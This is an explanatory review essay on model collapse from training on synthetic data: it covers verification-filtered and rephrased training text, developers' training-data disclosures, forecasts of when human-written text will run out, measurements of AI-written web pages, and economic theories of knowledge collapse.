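The linear model is unusually well behaved, and Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, examined how far its reassuring result extends. They studied maximum likelihood training in which each generation's synthetic data is added to all earlier data and no new real data arrives, so after T generations the real share is only 1/T. They proved that every model stays close to the truth if small changes in the parameters always cause small, smooth changes in the distribution and the data can distinguish between nearby parameter values. The data needed per generation grows only as a power of log T.

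Without such conditions, accumulation can fail immediately. In their example, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The family of models can also put a little probability between 2 and 3, half of it in a spike whose location is chosen during fitting. The spike becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows. The largest number in a finite sample always falls slightly short of 1, and because of how the family links its parameters, the best fit then gives the region between 2 and 3 a tiny probability, about 1/(4n) for n data points. The first model is almost perfect, but when it generates n points of its own, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The next fit places a narrow spike on that point because this makes the data far more probable under the model. The weight this requires distorts the whole distribution, even though the real data are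 still in the training set.

A second construction collapses at every sample size, and the number of generations this takes can grow arbitrarily slowly with the sample size. Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial and think such failures require abrupt changes like the narrowing spike. They also argue that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. This is plausible for the smoothness condition, but more doubtful for the condition that data can distinguish nearby parameter values, because large networks have many redundant parameters and different settings can produce the same output.

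In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached the much more pessimistic conclusion that even 1 percent synthetic data can cause collapse. They also analysed linear regression, but their synthetic data made up a fixed share p of the training set and came from a source with fixed errors. For large training sets, the test error is about σ²d/n + p²c², where n is the total number of examples and c² measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth. More data shrink only the first term, so the model stops improving once its error gets close to p²c².

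If σ² and c² both equal 1, a synthetic share of 1 percent puts the error floor at 0.0001. Sampling error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per input, so for most purposes nobody would notice the floor. At a share of 10 percent, the floor is 0.01, which equals the sampling error with 100 examples per input. Dohmatob and colleagues also tried giving synthetic examples less weight. Any fixed weight above zero leaves a floor, and with plenty of real data the best weight approaches zero.

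The error floor does not contradict the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported, because they defined collapse as error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues defined it as error that stops shrinking as data are added. Accumulation without fresh real data still leads to the second kind of collapse. The contaminated loop that Wang and colleagues analysed avoids the floor because its synthetic source improves along with the model. Synthetic text already on the web is closer to the fixed source, since old chatbot output does not improve after it is posted.

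The evidence from language models is more limited than the 1 percent claim suggests. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on a mix of children's stories, themselves written by another language model, and the output of an earlier copy of the model. With synthetic stories in the mix, performance improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but that is an extrapolation. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 30 billion tokens and worse beyond that. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that in large-scale pre-training, a single round on synthetic data does not necessarily worsen performance on held-out text. Most of the benefit came from rephrased documents, while textbook-style synthetic text often worsened performance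 even when most of the mixture was natural text.

### Models that train on one another

The loops discussed so far each contain a single model, but developers often train on synthetic data from other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Sources of natural data have no incoming arrows. A model that is never retrained also counts as a stable source, because its errors stay fixed. In each round, every other model retrains on new data from the sources and models with arrows pointing to it.

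One example is a network of two stable sources and four models. Both stable sources feed model A, and A feeds model B. Model C trains only on its own output, and model D trains on C's output and one of the stable sources. A and B do not collapse, although B gets no data directly from a stable source. C collapses because its own output replaces its training data in each round. D also collapses, despite its stable source, because C's growing errors keep entering its training data. In general, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no path back to a stable source.

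Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and for a broader class of statistical methods, and their simulations gave the same result. To judge the risk, developers therefore have to know both their own share of human data and what their suppliers trained on.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines whether a small disturbance dies out when each model trains on a mix of its own real data and other models' output. If two models train on each other's output, an error in one changes the other's training data, and the second model's altered output then enters the first model's training data. The stability guarantee requires that an error shrink, on average, each time it goes around this loop. The guarantee fails when models give synthetic data too much weight or respond too strongly to it.

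In a stable network of models that train on one another's output, every model could keep working well while the differences between them faded. Wei and colleagues gave the models different real data, as might happen if one company trained mainly on Japanese sources and another on Brazilian ones. They proved an upper limit on how different the models can remain once the network has settled, and training on one another's output pulls the models closer together.

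## How selected and checked synthetic data improves models

A model that trains on everything its predecessor wrote gets no guidance about which parts are worth learning. Developers who make synthetic data on purpose supply that guidance by choosing the documents a generator works from, telling it what kind of text to write, or discarding output that fails a check. Such data can put information the model would have encountered anyway into a form it learns faster, and it can add information the generator lacked.

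### Where outside information enters

In rephrasing, a developer asks a language model to rewrite an existing document, such as a web page, as clear prose or as questions and answers, then trains a new model on the result. For example, a gardener's rambling post about tomato blight might become five clear sentences about which varieties survived and when the disease appeared. The outside information comes from the gardener's post, while the language model contributes the style and sometimes introduces mistakes. These mistakes don't build up over generations as long as each rewrite is made from the original page and not from an earlier rewrite.

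To generate a textbook, the developer gives a model only a seed, such as a keyword or a chapter outline. Given "blight", the model would write a chapter on plant disease from its training data, without the gardener's observations. The seed sets the topic, and nearly everything else comes from the model, including gaps and invented facts. The open model Mixtral generated Cosmopedia, a public collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, in this way.

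A developer can also generate many answers to each question and keep those that pass a check. The outside information then comes from the check and the choice of questions, since a model trained on the kept answers improves at whatever the questions test. Picking the best of 50 answers adds at most 5.6 bits of information, but the generator may have been unable to supply them itself.

### Rephrased text and generated textbooks in pre-training

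*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a paper by Meta researchers, compares training on rephrased web pages with training on generated textbook chapters. The researchers trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The natural text was an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting pages from this archive or writing textbook chapters from keywords found in it. The researchers then measured the trained models' average prediction loss on unseen English text.

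At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same penalty 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did. In a finer search over roughly 400 models, the best share of rephrased text was usually about 30 percent.

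Part of this speed-up probably comes from the poor quality of the comparison text, because rewriting an unfiltered web page also cleans it. The researchers found no further explanation in word counts. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, and the raw archive matched the test text most closely, yet training on the archive alone did not produce the best models.

With the data fixed at 50 billion tokens, the textbook mixture's advantage over web text shrank as models grew, and a two-thirds share of rephrased text became slightly worse than a one-third share. In the fitted curves, rephrased text alone also performed worse than web text for large models. This trend matters because leading models have far more than 3 billion parameters, but the study did not include models that large, so it is unconfirmed at that scale.

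Rephrasing also helps when the comparison text is already well filtered, so cleaning cannot be the whole explanation. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens at the AI company Hugging Face to find out which kinds of rewriting work. They turned educational web pages into four formats and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Training on DCLM, the best filtered web collection they tested, gave an average score of 13.8 out of 100 on 12 benchmarks. Training on just the web pages that made up half of each training mixture gave 11.8.

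| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Lists of frequent questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The original web text helped most on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible way to do a household task, where synthetic formats did consistently worse than DCLM. The synthetic formats did much better on reading comprehension, but Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of this gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the benchmarks. That may be why their best mixtures were 60 to 80 percent synthetic, compared with about 30 percent in the Meta study, which measured how well models predict ordinary text. The best mixture probably depends on whether a developer wants good benchmark scores or a faithful model of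 human writing.

If the facts come from the source document, a more knowledgeable generator should add little, and both studies found this. Text from a 27-billion-parameter generator produced slightly worse models than text from a 1-billion-parameter generator of the same family. In the Meta study, an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter generator did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

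The variety of the synthetic data mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 followed the instructions for word problems perfectly, while only 68 percent of the outputs from SmolLM2, another small open model, had complete solutions. SmolLM2's text nevertheless trained better models. In a sample of 10,000 outputs per model, 7,619 of Qwen's began with the same word, "Problem", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the better results from SmolLM2's text to Qwen's repetition, although the correlation they measured between rigid formatting and poor results was modest.

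Generated textbooks gain much of their value from condensing what is already on the web. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) compared Cosmopedia, a set of generated textbooks, with plain summaries of web text. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion extra tokens. Models whose extra tokens repeated the same web text averaged 45.5 percent on 14 benchmarks. Summaries of that text raised the average to 46.7 percent, and Cosmopedia raised it to 47.1 percent. The summaries produced three quarters of Cosmopedia's gain, even though a smaller model wrote them from a one-line instruction.

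DatologyAI also tested whether a model can make new data by continuing existing documents. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text plus machine-written continuations scored 46.2 percent, the same as one trained on 20 billion tokens of real text. The company points out that the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added facts from that training. DatologyAI's rephrasing method scored 50.4 percent, well above the full set of real data. The company sells data curation, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence than this figure.

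### How good a check has to be

Rephrasing takes its facts from documents people wrote, but checking can work even when the generator writes everything, provided that it produces some good answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Beyond Model Collapse*, using a small model that predicted the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. They trained the model on 200,000 solved examples and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 1 percent.

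The model's first choice was correct for about 20 percent of matrices. When it proposed 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60 percent of matrices, but the model often failed to identify a correct one. The candidate it rated most probable was right only 19 percent of the time.

Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's output. Without checking, a new model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the original data, did worse than the generator. A perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. To find out how poor a check could be and still help, they kept every correct answer and let through a fixed fraction of the wrong ones.

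Their theory explains why an imperfect check can be enough. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the generator is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The right answers that survive make up (1 − p)φ of the total, and the wrong ones pψ. A model trained on a great many surviving answers learns the majority answer, so it ends up right if

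p < φ / (φ + ψ).

The right-hand side, which Feng and colleagues call p*, measures how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. Without a verifier, p* is 0.5, so the generator has to be right more than half the time. If the verifier keeps 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, p* is 0.75, and the generator can be wrong almost three quarters of the time. Testing whether a program compiles is a weak check by this standard, which fits the earlier decline of code models despite such a filter.

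In the eigenvalue experiment, the new model outperformed its generator once p* passed roughly 0.65. That value corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and about 54 percent of the wrong ones, and is not the share of verdicts that were correct. Less than a third of the answers accepted at that level were right. The two-answer formula would have required a p* above 0.8. The threshold was probably lower in the experiment because wrong predictions differ from one another while correct ones agree.

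The check in this experiment needed the true eigenvalues, so the researchers could have trained on those directly. Checking is worthwhile when it takes less work than producing the answer, as when a program can be checked by running a set of tests.

Feng and colleagues also tried a task without a definite right answer. They took a collection of news articles with professionally written summaries, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B language model on an eighth of it, and had the model summarise every article. They scored each machine summary by how many words it shared with the professional one and kept the top eighth. A model trained on this selection beat a model trained on all the professional summaries. The selection depended on the professional summaries, even though the new model never trained on most of them.

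The newer Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries was about as useful as choosing at random. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own output, keeping the summaries it rated most probable. The gain came from picking easy articles out of a larger pool than it had trained on, not from better summaries of any given article, so the new information came from the articles. The test of judging was crude, since it used only the probability Llama-3 assigned to each summary, but it shows that writing well and selecting well are separate abilities.

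### Repeated checking ends at the verifier's standard

One round of checking can make a model better than the one that generated its training data, but developers may want to repeat the process many times. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of repeated rounds on linear regression, the method used earlier to predict house prices. The verifier has its own estimate of the true weights. It accepts an artificial sale if the price is close enough to what that estimate predicts, and it outputs only yes or no.

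In a single round, filtering removes some of the random error in the model's weights and pulls them towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves if the verifier is accurate enough that the reduction in random error outweighs any error the pull adds. Over many rounds, the pull has the larger effect, because each round shrinks the expected gap between the model and the verifier's estimate by a constant factor. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the gap goes to zero. Without a verifier, the weights only drift randomly, as described earlier.

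For example, suppose houses in a town cost 5,000 euros per square metre, a valuer believes they cost 5,200, and a model trained on a few sales starts with an estimate of 4,000. If each round closes a fifth of the gap to the valuer's figure, the model reaches about 5,000 after eight rounds. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would conclude that checking had removed the error. After thirty rounds, the model's estimate is nearly 5,200, and it has lost some of the accuracy it gained. With a stricter valuer, who accepts fewer sales, the model would approach 5,200 sooner but still end up there.

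Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network, the verifier, picked out the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for the generator to train on. The verifier had been trained on 60,000 real digits. The generator's Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The generator had gained much of the benefit of the larger set through the verifier's selections alone. Verifiers trained on fewer digits gave smaller gains, and some made the images worse.

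Improvement stopped partly because the verifier rejected unusual digits more often than ordinary ones. Rare cases can thus be lost through filtering, as well as by chance when a sample omits them. Yi and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the output people prefer drives a model towards the highest-rated cases and removes the variety among them. A quality check therefore doesn't protect rare cases unless it rewards them in some way.

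A human verifier can improve a model only up to the quality that the person can recognise, which is usually higher than the quality the person can produce. An editor who could not write a brilliant summary may still pick one out of twenty, and repeated training can pass that ability to the model. Once the model matches the editor, further verdicts of the same kind only keep it at that level, and they pull it back in any respect where it was already better. A grader who tends to mistake confidence for correctness will, over many rounds, produce a confident model. However, the theory assumes that the verifier's standard stays fixed, and people learn. When an editor changes her mind after reading something new, the standard the model is trained towards changes too.

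Human checking would also take a lot of time at the scale the theory requires. In one simulation by Yi and colleagues, the number of examples per round grew from 100 to 5,500 over 60 rounds, for a total of about 168,000, even though the model was a very small regression. Checking each example for one minute would take a person about 2,800 hours.

Machine verifiers can handle such numbers easily, but their standards come from different sources. A test suite or proof checker applies explicit rules, so within what those rules cover it is close to the unbiased verifier that, in the theory, lets a model keep improving until it reaches the truth. It doesn't check qualities outside the rules, so a program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain. When another language model does the checking, the model being trained improves toward the checker's standard, which the checker acquired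 largely from human text and human ratings. The information then comes from people indirectly and carries their mistakes.

### What developers disclose

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about the synthetic data in their leading models. One is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to state whether they use synthetic data generation and lets them choose whether to explain its purpose, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted statements when the law took effect. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI says it also uses synthetic data to develop its systems. The trade publication PYMNTS noted that both companies' statements give only general categories and name no specific datasets.

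Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content that follows an official template, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, and these fell far short of the template.

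Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows the template. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, the highest range on the form, and lists synthetic data in both the text and the images. Language models, vision-language models and speech-to-text models produced this data, and some of them were unreleased Anthropic models. The category is loose, since it includes speech-to-text output, and a machine transcript of a lecture consists mostly of the lecturer's own words. The summary doesn't give the synthetic share, or how much of the synthetic data Anthropic rephrased from documents, generated from seeds or filtered with a verifier. The AI Accountability Lab's independent evaluation of the summary, *Claude Opus 5*, concluded that Anthropic describes its training data mostly at a high level.

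OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. In the simulated loops that lost variety fastest, each generation started from the previous one's weights, but at least this leading model did not.

These disclosures confirm that leading developers use synthetic data, but they are too vague to show how much it improved any model. They are more specific about new human material. Anthropic's crawler collected web pages for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, the month of the model's release. Anthropic also trained the model on chats and coding sessions that users allowed it to use, feedback they sent in, and text from physical documents the company had acquired.

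## Whether a fixed archive of human writing is enough

The real data that keep repeated training stable could all come from the archive. A developer can train the hundredth model on the same encyclopedia as the first. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one trained on its predecessor's output. After twelve generations, only a fifth of the rare words were left in the training text. When Le kept all the earlier texts in the training set, every rare word remained. The last model still predicted unseen sentences by Darwin less well than the first, with a perplexity 1.3 times as high, probably because the training set also contained a lot of garbled model output.

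Developers also get more out of the same text each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly by using data more efficiently. Training on the same text repeatedly also helps. In the experiments the paper relies on, extra passes helped at most as much as having 3 to 15 times more text, and reaching the upper end of that range takes impractically many passes.

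### How much text there is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published the first well-known forecast of when AI developers would run out of training text. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The 2024 revision estimated the amount of text on the web from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gave about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers assumed that 10 to 40 percent of this text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough for training and that developers can use it several times. Epoch AI's summary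 puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach the effective stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training smaller models on more text makes them cheaper to run but would bring that date forward, to 2027 if developers used five times the usual amount of text per parameter.

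Epoch AI moved its forecast of when high-quality text will run out from 2024, the central estimate in the first version, to 2028, for two reasons. The first version had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated text, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. The finding that models can benefit from several passes over the same text raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

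The current forecast is hard to check. On the 2.4-fold trend, the largest training sets would hold nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. The K2-Horizon corpus has 22 trillion, including a great deal of synthetic text, and Anthropic has disclosed only that the figure for Claude Opus 5 is "more than 10 trillion". The leading developers may therefore be on the trend or well below it. Running out of data would not stop progress at once. Epoch AI calculated that with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep building larger models and gain about as much as they would from 100 times more computation before the gains leveled off.

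Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, about as much as the effective stock. Much of it is on social media and messaging services that crawlers cannot read, and the researchers think it is mostly of lower quality than ordinary web text. They also consider training on private messages a grave violation of privacy. If only volume mattered, new writing would add little that a developer could use, and the archive would be the better source.

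### What goes out of date and what nobody wrote down

The archive describes the world as it was when people wrote. Le puts this kind of loss and the loss from imperfect copying into one equation. Let q be the share of facts that a model gets right, and φ the chance that fresh human data supply a given fact. Let σ be the chance that training on the previous model's output passes the fact on, and u the chance that the fact changes between generations. Then

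q(next) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q.

Suppose copying is perfect (σ = 1) and 5 percent of facts change each generation. With no fresh data, the share of correct facts falls by 5 percent each generation, reaching 60 percent after ten. If fresh data supply a fifth of all facts each generation, the share settles at 83 percent. The remaining 17 percent are facts that used to be true, and the model cannot distinguish them from current ones.

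Le tested the equation with OPT-125M, the small language model used in the experiments on model collapse, and 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. He measured φ and σ while the facts stayed fixed, then used them to predict what would happen when the facts changed. For facts of medium and low frequency, his predictions of accuracy and of outdated answers were within 0.03 on average. Models that started from their predecessor's weights remembered more when the facts stayed fixed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. The models were tiny and the facts artificial, but the equation doesn't depend on the size of the model.

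The archive also omits whatever nobody wrote down. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much useful knowledge concerns the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is scattered over many people, and most of it goes out of date before anyone could put it in a book. Tacit skill is also missing, because people who have it cannot fully put it into words. A baker may know by touch when dough has rested long enough but be unable to explain it in writing to a beginner. Experts pass such skills on by working alongside novices. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite a model by Enrique Ide in which firms' automation of entry-level work makes these skills harder to pass on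 and can slow long-run economic growth.

### How much new text machines write

Since late 2022, developers who want new human writing have had to separate it from machine writing. ITPro's *What is model collapse and why is it a risk* reports a 2025 count by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs classified 2.5 percent of 900,000 English-language web pages as purely AI-generated and 71.7 percent as a mix of human and AI writing.

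A Pew Research Center count gave much lower figures. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of them. Many pages in the snapshot are older than ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022. Among pages published after that date, the share was 35 percent.

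The two counts differ at least partly because they define AI writing differently. Pew counted a page if the detector scored it at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). A page whose author asked a chatbot to smooth two paragraphs could easily count as AI writing in one survey and not in another. The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026) mentions a third estimate, from the firm Graphite Growth, that AI has now written as many online articles as people have.

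According to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code. The 35 percent figure is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages, and pages with dates may differ from the rest of the web. However, Pew notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35 percent for new websites.

The detector also flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021 and early 2022, and nearly all of those flags must be false alarms. That error hardly affects an estimate of 10 percent, but the detector flagged only about 1 percent of university and government pages in January 2026, so those flags could be mostly false alarms too. The .gov share was based on about five flagged pages out of 669. Old pages contain almost no machine text, so they can't be used to measure how much of it the detector misses.

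Pew checked Open Pangram against a commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96 percent of pages. Because each classifies most pages as human, they would agree on roughly 90 percent by chance. If the two flagged similar numbers of pages, they disagreed on about half of the pages that either one flagged. Errors in both directions can cancel out in an estimate of the overall percentage of AI-written pages, but a developer who wants to remove those pages from a corpus has to decide about each page.

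Detectors of writing style cannot identify where the ideas in a text came from. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a paper on chatbots that retrieve their own earlier answers, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them herself. A detector would rightly classify the prose as human, even though the model chose the films.

All this makes text from before ChatGPT more valuable, because its date is good evidence that a person wrote it. Such text also provides a baseline for judging other text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a whole collection of unknown origin for synthetic text. The tool measures the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for each text differ. It then compares the results with those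 for a sample known to predate generative AI. Without a comparable sample, the tool gives false alarms on legal, clinical and programming texts, which are naturally repetitive. In the paper's small test, synthetic text did not measurably hurt a model fine-tuned on the collection, and removing too much text was also risky.

Text from before 2022 cannot describe anything that has happened since, so developers have to choose between text that is certainly human and text that is up to date. Current levels of contamination still leave them room to use newer text. If 35 percent of new text is synthetic, 65 percent is human, well above the 50 percent at which learning slows down in the simplest calculation of contaminated training.

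### Where the programmers' questions went

People may also publish less because they can ask a model. Most of the evidence concerns Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the earliest of these studies, compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two sites for mathematical questions, all of whose users had less reason or less opportunity to use ChatGPT. Relative to those sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the decline at about a quarter within six months. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared only the periods before and after the release and found 22 percent fewer answers and 26 percent fewer questions with an accepted answer. Kallel and El Louadi (2026),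 in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, report that the decline has continued and that activity is back to levels last seen years earlier.

The drop in posts doesn't clearly show how much knowledge was lost. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the largest drops were in questions about the most widely used programming languages. Many of those questions had probably been asked before in some form. The paper also cites research showing that the remaining questions are more complex and better documented. But the 2023 study found that votes on posts stayed about the same, and interpreted this as a sign that quality had not changed. If only trivial questions had disappeared, average quality should have risen.

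Kallel and El Louadi add that the reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case, people are still solving problems and writing about them, but the public can't see what they write. An AI company that trains on its users' conversations could receive more than it did from Stack Overflow, including failed attempts and users' reports of whether a fix worked. Other AI companies and programmers who search the web would receive less.

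People also read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute, according to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

### Theories of knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is a decline in what people know, not in what models know. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) credits the term to Andrew Peterson, who used it for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. In his mechanism, as *Doom Researching* (2026) explains it, language models tend to write near the centre of their training distribution, so people who rely on them mostly encounter that centre. Those people's writing then enters the next model's training data, and the narrowing can happen even if every answer is correct.

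Acemoglu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result by modeling people's incentives to learn. In their model, each decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. A doctor who works on a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. She ignores that addition when deciding how hard to work because it benefits everyone else. AI gives her information about the case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

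General knowledge also ages because the world drifts. Its stock, X, is the precision of the community's best estimate, meaning one divided by the estimate's variance. If I people each put in effort e, and one unit of effort adds one unit of precision, then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + I × e) + Σ²,

where Σ² measures the drift in each period. When X is small, drift removes about Σ²X² per period, so the community has to put in effort of that order to stand still. The reward for effort is proportional to the chance of getting the general part right, which is roughly proportional to √X.

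Whether the stock X recovers after a fall depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If this elasticity is ε, effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), and the stock recovers only if ε is below 4. With ε = 2, halving X halves people's effort but cuts the effort needed to maintain the stock to a quarter, so the stock recovers. With ε = 6, halving X cuts people's effort to an eighth, which is less than the quarter needed, so the stock shrinks further.

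Above that line, a community's starting stock of general knowledge determines whether it ends up with plenty or collapses to none. More accurate AI raises the starting stock needed to avoid collapse, and past a certain accuracy every community collapses. Below the line, knowledge does not collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces the long-run stock. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people's welfare generally rises with the accuracy of AI at first and then falls. They propose that regulators could suppress AI advice until knowledge has recovered, and then limit its accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps.

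An elasticity of 4 is high, because it means that people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for it fell by 10 percent. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the figure, and that professional standards, curiosity and obligation all lower it. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about medical training, which requires doctors to learn a minimum. The mathematics of a trap is sound, but nobody knows whether any real profession is above the threshold.

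The result also depends on the assumption that only human effort adds to general knowledge. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add its own discoveries, as it can in games or formal proofs, where a program can check the answers. These discoveries add a constant to X + I × e, which keeps the stock from falling to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical generations that don't overlap, and people who all like the same things. If some people keep learning for pleasure whatever the reward, their effort also adds a constant and prevents total collapse.

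People who save effort by using AI may put it into other work. Kallel and El Louadi cite field studies in which AI helped customer-support agents and office professionals work faster. If workers used the time they saved on harder problems and published what they learned, general knowledge could grow. They consider this the main test of the theory, since the mechanism would fail entirely if workers systematically shifted their effort this way.

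Le's version does not depend on a special elasticity. It builds on a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in which an individual can find out what is currently true at a cost or copy someone else for free. If people can ask an AI for free, they do so until asking and finding out are equally worthwhile. For example, if finding out costs a fifth of what the right answer is worth, people go on asking until the model is right only 80 percent of the time. If 5 percent of facts again change in each generation and copying is perfect, Le's equation implies that fresh data must supply about a sixth of all facts in each generation to keep the model at 80 percent. Some people therefore keep finding out for themselves, but users as a group end up no better off than if everyone had done so. Le identifies conditions under which people can stably avoid this outcome by checking the model's answers and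 looking for themselves when an answer fails.

How an AI system gathers people's knowledge also matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that a system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs cannot reliably improve what they learn. They also find that several systems trained on local or specialised data do better than one global system, which fits Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is local.

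### What developers pay for

What developers buy suggests what they think the archive lacks. They do not pay people to write ordinary text in bulk because, as Villalobos and colleagues show, it would be too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, roughly as much as Common Crawl, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that the leading laboratories spent far more on computation than on data, but expected them to spend far more on data if it became the bottleneck.

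AI companies do pay for smaller amounts of particular kinds of human input, such as the expert judgments that Mercor sells. Stack Overflow agreed in 2024 to supply its developers' knowledge to OpenAI. The new human material that Anthropic used for Opus 5 included physical documents, which add to the archive of existing writing, and users' chats and coding sessions, which are part of the continuing flow of new data. Companies usually get such sessions in return for a service, without paying for them separately, so spending on licences and expert work understates the value of user data. This spending is better evidence of the value of human judgments and recent problems than of the value of new prose.

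### People or instruments

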